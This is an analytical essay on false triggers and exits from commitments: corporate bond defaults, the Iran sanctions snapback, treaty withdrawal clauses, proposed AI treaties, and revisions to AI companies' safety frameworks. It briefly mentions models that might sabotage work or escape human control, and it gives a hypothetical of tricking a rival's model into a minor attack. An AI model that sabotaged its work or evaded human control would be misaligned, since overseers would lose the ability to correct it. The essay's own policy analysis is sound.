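The telecommunications company Windstream tried to evade a condition that an investor later used against it. It had promised holders of one set of its notes that neither it nor its main subsidiaries would sell property and lease it back without meeting certain conditions. In 2015 the subsidiaries transferred cables and other network property to a new property trust, but Windstream's parent company, which had no operations of its own, signed the lease. The subsidiaries kept using the network and supplied the money for the rent, about $650 million a year.

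Windstream argued that the subsidiaries had not leased the property back, because a different company had signed the lease. Windstream's former general counsel admitted at trial that one reason for this arrangement was to avoid "a clear violation" (Furman, 2019, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*). The subsidiaries had also told state regulators repeatedly that they would lease the property back.

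Nobody enforced the promise for two years. Then the hedge fund Aurelius bought more than 25% of the notes, enough to give formal notice of a breach, which it did in September 2017. Windstream had 60 days to fix the breach. Instead, it tried to outvote Aurelius through an exchange that issued new notes to investors who agreed to waive the breach. Judge Jesse Furman later held the waiver invalid, partly because the exchange had increased Windstream's debt by about $40 million, which the contract did not allow.

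On 15 February 2019 Furman ruled that the subsidiaries had in substance leased the network, regardless of who had signed the lease. He called Windstream's manoeuvres "too cute by half" and awarded Aurelius about $310 million. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

Windstream accused Aurelius of manipulating the market to profit from credit default swaps. Many people in the market believed this, but the size of any swap position never became public. Aurelius also had a simpler way to profit, because it had probably paid about 75 cents on the dollar for its notes and would have earned roughly a third if they were repaid in full. In its public reply to Windstream, Aurelius (2019) wrote that it expected a surety bond to pay its notes in full once Windstream lost its appeal. Bankruptcy sharply reduced the value of those notes, so Aurelius would have benefited from it only if the fund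 held a lot of swaps.

Furman's reading of the promise was sound, so this was a false trigger only in a limited sense. Windstream had done what it promised not to do, and creditors had reason to object to losing property that the company considered essential. But the contract let any investor with 25% of the notes demand a response that could ruin the company, even if that investor would gain from its ruin. After the case, some borrowers began to restrict the votes of lenders who profit from a default. Milbank described a provision in a loan to Sirius Computer Solutions as perhaps the first publicly reported example.

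In December 2017 the committee that rules on swaps unanimously found that Windstream had not failed to pay. Fourteen months later, Furman decided that the whole debt had been due on 7 December 2017. Asked again, the committee still found no failure to pay, which Jones Day's *Windstream* (2019) attributes to a rule that disregards credit events more than 60 days before a request. The bankruptcy did trigger the swaps, but buyers whose protection had expired in 2018 received nothing. The committee had decided quickly on limited information, and the court's more thorough decision came too late to help those buyers.

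### Sanctions that return without a vote

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Resolution 2231 let any "participant" in the deal bring them back by notifying the Council that Iran was failing significantly to keep its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one permanent member could restore the sanctions even if the other 14 Council members objected. This process became known as "snapback".

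The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions anyway, arguing that Security Council Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the deal. According to Security Council Report's *December 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), the United States considered the deal a non-binding political arrangement, separate from the resolution, and argued that leaving the deal therefore did not affect its rights under the resolution.

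Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote that the United States had lost the right to use snapback when it withdrew, according to The Iran Primer. The American reading had some support in the text, since nobody had amended the list of participants. But it would have let a state abandon the deal and still punish Iran for failing to honour it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, which was the kind of breach snapback was meant to address, so the dispute was about who could invoke it.

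Indonesia and then Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, declined to act because members disagreed. On 19 September the Secretary-General wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone had triggered snapback and that his staff would wait for the Council's direction. The next day, the United States declared that all the sanctions were back. Most governments disregarded the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

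Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, started the process again in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later the Council also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported.

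Britain says in a United Nations transcript that the snapback process finished on 28 September 2025 and put six earlier resolutions back into force. Russia says in another that nobody validly triggered snapback and that the remaining restrictions expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans had a much stronger claim than the United States did in 2020, because nobody could argue that they had left the deal.

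Even so, they could not make the response fully automatic. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to overrule an attempt by Russia and China to block discussion of the committee that oversees the sanctions, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. That September the committee still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

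### Why somebody would set off a false trigger

False triggers are most likely when someone outside the original bargain gains from the response, the triggering event is easy to produce, and the response is automatic. Hovnanian's deal had all three features. The $1.04 million was a payment within one group of companies, GSO could have received more than 100 times as much, and a credit event would have required the sellers to pay whether or not Hovnanian was in trouble.

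A scheme is worth trying if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. If arranging a default costs $5 million and pays $133 million, a 4% chance of success is enough. ISDA's change lowers that chance, and its optional pricing term lowers the gain. A higher payment threshold would have helped less, because Hovnanian's subsidiary could have bought more bonds.

The case against Windstream was far more expensive to bring than the American attempt at snapback. Aurelius had to buy a large share of the notes and litigate for well over a year, and it could not have won if Windstream had kept its promise. The snapback attempt needed little more than a letter, but it failed because other governments and UN officials had to carry out the response and they did not.

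### Models that cross a compute threshold without being dangerous

A compute threshold can be triggered falsely even when no one is trying to manipulate it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 59% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while the Llama model scored 51%.

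If a model as capable as V3 does not need the extra duties, the Llama model probably didn't need them either. Or both may have needed them, and the threshold missed V3. A test of science knowledge cannot show which is true, because it does not measure the dangers the EU had in mind.

Epoch AI counted more than 30 models over the 10^25 FLOP threshold by June 2025, up from about 20 six months earlier. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would have crossed it by the end of 2028. They expected a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

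Nobody has tested every model over the threshold for dangerous abilities, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the triggers are false. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models that are well behind the best. The same thing happened when American chip rules covered a gaming card. The burden on an AI developer is fairly modest, because the EU requires risk assessments and paperwork, not a halt, and lets the developer argue that its model is harmless. A company is also unlikely to set off a false trigger deliberately, because it would have to pay for a large training run and would then be subject to the duties itself.

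### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, included a trigger that OpenAI could set off by itself. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The board would have had little to lose by declaring AGI, and doing so could have freed OpenAI from its largest commercial obligations, so Microsoft had to worry that the board would declare it falsely. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which would be $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion.

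The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This test makes AGI harder to declare arbitrarily, but it measures profit rather than capability, and a popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most jobs.

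In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also made less depend on a declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue share, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

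OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer stop the payments or cut Microsoft off from the models. OpenAI had not declared AGI under the earlier terms, so nobody learned how well the panel would have worked.

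### Could a rival set off a shared pause?

There is no record of a company setting off a pause to hold back its competitors, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose several AI companies agree to stop all large training runs for six months if any member's model passes a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The leading company is six months ahead of a smaller member, whose training runs are still too small for the pause to cover, so a pause would let the smaller company catch up.

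That company could fine-tune a harmless old model on the test's questions and answers so that it passed, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. If the agreement also covered incidents, a competitor could trick the leader's model into carrying out a minor but reportable attack. A trigger based on compute would be harder to abuse, because the company would have to pay for a large training run, but it would be less closely tied to the danger.

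The other members could stop training for one week while an independent tester retested the model with new questions. A false trigger would then delay the leader by a week instead of six months. The smaller company would gain little and would risk its reputation if the tester discovered what it had done. However, the tester could make mistakes or face pressure from members that wanted to keep training, so a real danger might go unaddressed.

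Members might also disagree about whether the trigger was valid, as governments did over Iran. Companies that kept training would then gain on those that stopped, and those that stopped might invoke clauses in their own safety frameworks that release them when rivals act.

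## How states leave treaties by the treaty's own terms

A state that dislikes a shared pause on AI development can leave the treaty instead of disputing whether the pause's trigger has been met. Most treaties allow this, and a state that follows the exit procedure breaks no promise. The other members must then rely on the withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a state may leave.

### What a withdrawal clause contains

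A withdrawal clause can limit the grounds for leaving and specify who judges whether those grounds exist. It usually sets a notice period, during which the departing state must still obey the treaty. A few clauses also impose duties that continue after the state leaves.

Suppose a treaty limits AI training and allows a member to leave in response to "a grave threat to its security", with six months' notice. A member that gives notice on 1 March must respect the limit until 1 September. If the member itself decides what counts as a grave threat, that requirement will hardly restrain it. From September it can train whatever it likes, unless the treaty also binds former members, for example by requiring continued inspections.

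If a treaty does not cover one of these points, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides default rules. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Situation | Default rule |
|---|---|
| The treaty has no withdrawal clause | No exit, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it; then at least 12 months' notice |
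| All parties consent | Exit or suspension at any time |
| One party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach | The other may end the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| Circumstances change fundamentally | Exit or suspension, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for joining, and the change radically transforms the remaining duties |
| A state changes its mind after giving notice | It may revoke the notice until the day it takes effect |
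| A state has left | Its future duties end, but rights and obligations already created under the treaty survive |

A suspension temporarily releases a state from its duties, but the state must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. A state that relies on a breach or a change of circumstances must normally give the other parties three months to object.

### How often states leave, and why treaties let them

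Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about one for every 21 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, which suggests that a few treaties lost many members. Some exits were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement. The count also excludes threats to leave. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability, and withdrew the notice after winning the changes it wanted.

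Easy exit can make a treaty stronger at first. Suppose a government thinks a treaty has an 80% chance of gaining it $10 billion and a 20% chance of costing it $60 billion. If the government can never leave, joining is worth −$4 billion on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60), so it stays out. If it could leave in time to limit the loss to $15 billion, joining would be worth $5 billion on average. For the same reason, governments may accept stricter limits if they can leave.

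But a member that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on complying, and some states will threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer concluded that negotiators have to balance these effects, since a clause that makes exit too hard may keep states from joining or lead members to break the treaty instead. This part of the argument is theoretical, and the counts of withdrawals do not test whether easier exit brings in more members or deeper promises.

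Prohibiting exit does not reliably stop states from leaving. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation had a withdrawal clause. They returned within a few years, and everyone agreed to treat the exits as temporary absences.

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully can still suffer for it. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it.

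### North Korea's last day of notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice and explain what those events are. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

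On 10 January 2003 North Korea lifted the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice and declared that it would be free of the treaty the next day. It counted only the one day that had remained in the notice period when the suspension began. If that was valid, North Korea could have left on a day's notice at any time in the previous nine and a half years, and the notice period no longer gave the other members useful warning.

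The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but has no rule for pausing one. The better reading is that North Korea revoked its notice in 1993 and had to start the notice period again, which would have kept it in the treaty until at least 10 April 2003. The NPT's members never formally settled the question. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many members do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty.

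The dispute made little difference to the weapons programme. The NPT did not require a departing state to give up the nuclear material and plants it had acquired as a member, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had the same "supreme interests" condition as the NPT and required six months' notice. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, because the treaty stopped it from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states.

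No such attack had happened, and the attacks of 11 September had involved hijacked airliners, not missiles. Critics could reasonably ask which extraordinary event had jeopardised America's supreme interests, but under the clause the United States could decide that for itself. Helfer quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who wrote in 1972 that such questions are "referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". Russia called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as a breach.

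A condition that a government judges for itself therefore does little more than make that government explain its decision in public. The notice period had more effect because it kept the United States bound by the treaty until 13 June 2002. The United States used those months to prepare, and within days of the treaty's end it began work on missile interceptor silos in Alaska.

### Suspension without a suspension clause

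New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Either country could have left with three months' notice. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced instead that Russia was suspending its participation, an option the treaty did not mention. Russia stopped sharing data and ruled out inspections, but promised to respect the limits on weapons.

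Russia accused the United States of failing to comply with New START and suspended its participation in the treaty. The Vienna Convention would have allowed Russia to suspend all or part of the treaty if the United States had committed a material breach. The United States denied the accusation, called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response. No court ruled on the dispute, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with the suspension still in place.

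Suspension had advantages over withdrawal for Russia. It took effect immediately and let Russia drop the duties it disliked while pressing the United States to observe the limits on warheads. A party to an AI treaty could likewise suspend inspections of its data centres while promising to stay within the limit on training. The other parties would have no good way to check whether it kept that promise.

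Ukraine also turned to suspension, because it wanted to leave the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines and prohibits exit in wartime. A member can withdraw for any reason if it fully explains that reason, and the withdrawal takes effect after six months. But if the member is engaged in an armed conflict on that date, it must wait until the conflict ends. Helfer notes that the Geneva Conventions have a similar rule.

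In 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland and Poland left early in 2026. All five were at peace, so the treaty's rule that delays withdrawal during armed conflict did not apply to them.

Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, could not leave in the same way because the convention would have continued to apply until the war was over. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Several other members objected that the convention does not permit suspension.

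Their objection is strong in law. A state can rely on a change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, and the drafters of a clause about armed conflict clearly foresaw that members might go to war. Ukraine could not rely on a Russian breach either, because Russia never joined. But the result is harsh for Ukraine, which must go without a weapon that its invader uses freely. The rule lets a state leave as a precaution before a war, but not once it has been attacked.

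### The Paris Agreement's delayed exit

The Paris Agreement on climate change, which took effect on 4 November 2016, barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then required them to wait another year before leaving. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. His administration gave notice on the first permitted day, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under President Biden 107 days later.

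The Paris Agreement's delay on withdrawal worked almost exactly as its supporters might have hoped, keeping the United States in for nearly all of Donald Trump's first term despite his opposition. When he returned to office in January 2025, the three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so the second exit took only the one-year notice period.

In 2017, Trump also had a faster way to leave the Paris Agreement. A state that leaves the UN's 1992 climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too, and the convention's own three-year bar on withdrawal had expired long before. By giving notice under the convention, Trump could have left both within a year, but he would have had to abandon a treaty that the Senate had approved.

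A long exit procedure also cannot make states do much while they remain in a treaty. According to Finke, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted new national climate plans by September 2025, although the plans were due that February.

### Exit terms in AI agreements

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the training of powerful models, but three proposals would.

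*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. Finke assumes a similar limit on compute and proposes that it last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory outlined in late 2024, would not restrict development until national AI safety institutes judged that systems were too close to escaping human control. Members would then halt potentially unsafe training.

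| Agreement | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None needed | Three to four months | None |
| MIRI draft | Extraordinary events, which the departing state judges | 12 months | Remove or disable large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
| Finke's proposal | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None specified |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty outline | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

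Under the Council of Europe's convention, a state's exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the organisation received its notice. If the notice arrives on 5 December 2026, the state leaves on 1 April 2027. This easy exit does limited harm, because leaving gives a state no military or technical advantage that the convention had denied it.

If states signed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty without adding an exit clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply. To withdraw, a member would have to show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, and then give at least a year's notice. Governments might hesitate to join on those terms, since nobody can predict when the institutes would call a halt or how long it would last.

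The MIRI draft borrows its "supreme interests" condition for withdrawal from arms control treaties. That condition did not stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty, and it would not stop a determined government from leaving this one. The main barrier is that a departing state must dismantle its large chip clusters during the 12 months of notice, while it is still a member. This would prevent it from leaving, as North Korea did, with everything it had built.

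After leaving, the state would still be subject to "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that those sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

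A government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips first, so the duty to dismantle depends on the threat behind it, which may not be credible against a nuclear power. The draft's notes therefore suggest technical barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

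Without such barriers, members would have to rely mainly on a departing state's concern for its reputation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why that concern may be too weak. They study an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but much the same problem applies to leaving a treaty. A state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power may dismiss a penalty that looks large today. Losing trade agreements, the kind of penalty Schmidt describes, would matter less to a government that expected to dominate its trading partners.

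### How far a state could advance during the notice period

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. The concern is that a country outside the treaty could buy enough chips to match the leading members and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began could be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could train without competition for eight months, which is longer than America's lead over China in AI, estimated by Finke at about seven months.

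Scher and colleagues want the longer withdrawal period because inspectors would need time to verify that a departing state had dismantled its clusters. They can accept a slow exit because their draft treaty lets members act directly against a state outside it, so members would not need to leave to compete with that state. The disagreement is about whether members could stop such a state. A slow exit is safer if they could, but it might leave the most careful countries behind if they couldn't.

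A notice period of four or 12 months is long at the present pace of AI progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the preceding four years. At that rate, four months would bring as much improvement as more than two years used to, and 12 months as much as seven years. Their calculation covers one measure at one company, and a state that obeyed a limit on training during its notice period would progress more slowly.

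If the treaty limited only training runs, a departing state could still lawfully prepare during the notice period by building data centres, stockpiling chips and testing new methods on small models. With 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, within 29 days of leaving. A notice period would protect the other states much better under the MIRI draft, which controls chips as well as training.

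The other members could respond by giving notice too. If a rival needed two weeks to decide, it would be free of the treaty two weeks after the first state, whether the notice period was four months or 12. The first state would gain a larger advantage by preparing in secret before it gave notice. In that case, a four-month notice period would give a surprised rival enough time to match the fastest construction on record, but not to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which would take 12 months under the fastest current plans.

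North Korea's manoeuvre would be more valuable under an AI treaty than it was under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could give four months' notice, suspend it on the last day, and then claim the right to leave overnight whenever its laboratories made a breakthrough. The MIRI draft does not specify whether a state that suspends its notice must restart the notice period.

A state can also leave a conditional treaty before the condition is met. Suppose a government's laboratories are six months from building a model that the safety institutes would judge too dangerous, which would trigger a halt. If the treaty requires four months' notice, the government could announce its withdrawal now, cite an unrelated security concern, and leave two months before the halt began. It would have complied with the treaty without ever having to pause development.

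## How companies rewrite or replace their own commitments

An AI company that wants to escape its own safety framework can amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so a change can apply without advance notice. A state that wants to leave a treaty, by contrast, usually has to wait out a notice period.

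A company that can amend its own commitment can get out of it even if the text has no exit clause, and what it mainly loses by doing so is trust. Suppose a pause would cost a company $3 billion in sales, while dropping its promise to pause would cost $500 million in lost customers and staff. The company would save $2.5 billion by amending the promise. It has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the pause would cost less than $500 million, and a long pause at a leading developer would probably cost far more.

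### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections for models at a given level of ability, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the next set in place before its models required it. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

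| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Makes testing rules more general; widens the exception for reckless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds roadmaps and risk reports |
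| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Some early changes followed small breaches. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the models tested and the danger level. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. Those are reasonable grounds, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but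 the company still changed the rules to resolve their conflict with its practice.

The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard requires protection against theft of a model's weights. It had always excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

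Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic may well be right, but it could have made this argument in October 2024, when it revised the list of attackers the standard covered. Because it waited until the month it first had to meet the standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a breach.

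Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

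Anthropic still addressed the subject despite the change. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Earlier versions presented security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers as a requirement for future models, but version 3.0 only recommends it for the industry.

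The company also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for signs of sabotage. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It can revise them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

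The other new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must estimate the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that the company uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

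Anthropic's old policy called for a pause if the company found that it could not keep the risk of a new model acceptably low. Version 3.0 lets the company publish that finding and continue, as long as it gives its reasons.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the new research threshold) and omits information a reader needs to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether a report omits too much. Version 3.2 improved on this by letting the Trust request a review in other cases and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic, like any company, remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

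### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies ended. The American government had turned towards competitiveness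 and growth. Some of the protections planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND judged that its own highest security standard was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safety levels so loosely that any model would comply. It rejected this option because such loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

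Critics argue that the promise to pause mattered for the situation in which competitors were close behind and a pause would hurt, since a company needs no promise to stop when stopping would do it little harm. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of that situation, though it acknowledges in version 3.0 that the situation had not yet arisen and describes the change as preparation. Earlier versions had already accounted for competition. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. To use it, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

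On this view, the old policy already solved the problem that Anthropic cited, publicly and by requiring a sacrifice. That sacrifice would also have made a pause a credible signal that the danger was real, which might have influenced governments in a way that a report cannot. Employees, customers and officials who had relied on the promise learned that it would last only until it became inconvenient, and they have less reason to believe the next one. Other companies that had copied the policy could now cite Anthropic when they weakened theirs.

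Williams and Freund shared several of these concerns, and their first reaction was negative. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the company had failed to correct the widespread impression that its pledge was binding. They also noted that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting, and argued that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

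They nevertheless came to a more favourable view. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and planned to use the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. No other company had a structured equivalent of the new reports on internal models, and Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

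The point about honesty is strong, but the point about incentives also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of its competitors, so it still benefits from a low estimate of the risk its models add. But it must now publish the comparison and get approval from the board and the Trust. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra that August also suggests that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks without falling behind, though it is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

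### Clauses that depend on competitors

When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

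Anthropic's clauses, in an appendix to version 3.0, start from the opposite end. OpenAI begins with high requirements and may lower them because of a rival. Anthropic begins with lower ones and raises them in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
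| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can contain the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it loosens its requirements, so uncertainty about rivals keeps them in force. Anthropic, however, has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty frees it to continue. If two companies are level and neither knows much about the other's safeguards, as is typical in a race, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies.

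Conditional clauses in different companies' commitments can also weaken each other. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests. Alder may lower its standard if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, as long as Alder's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Birch has promised to delay any model less protected than Alder's, but only while Birch has strong evidence that Alder's safeguards work.

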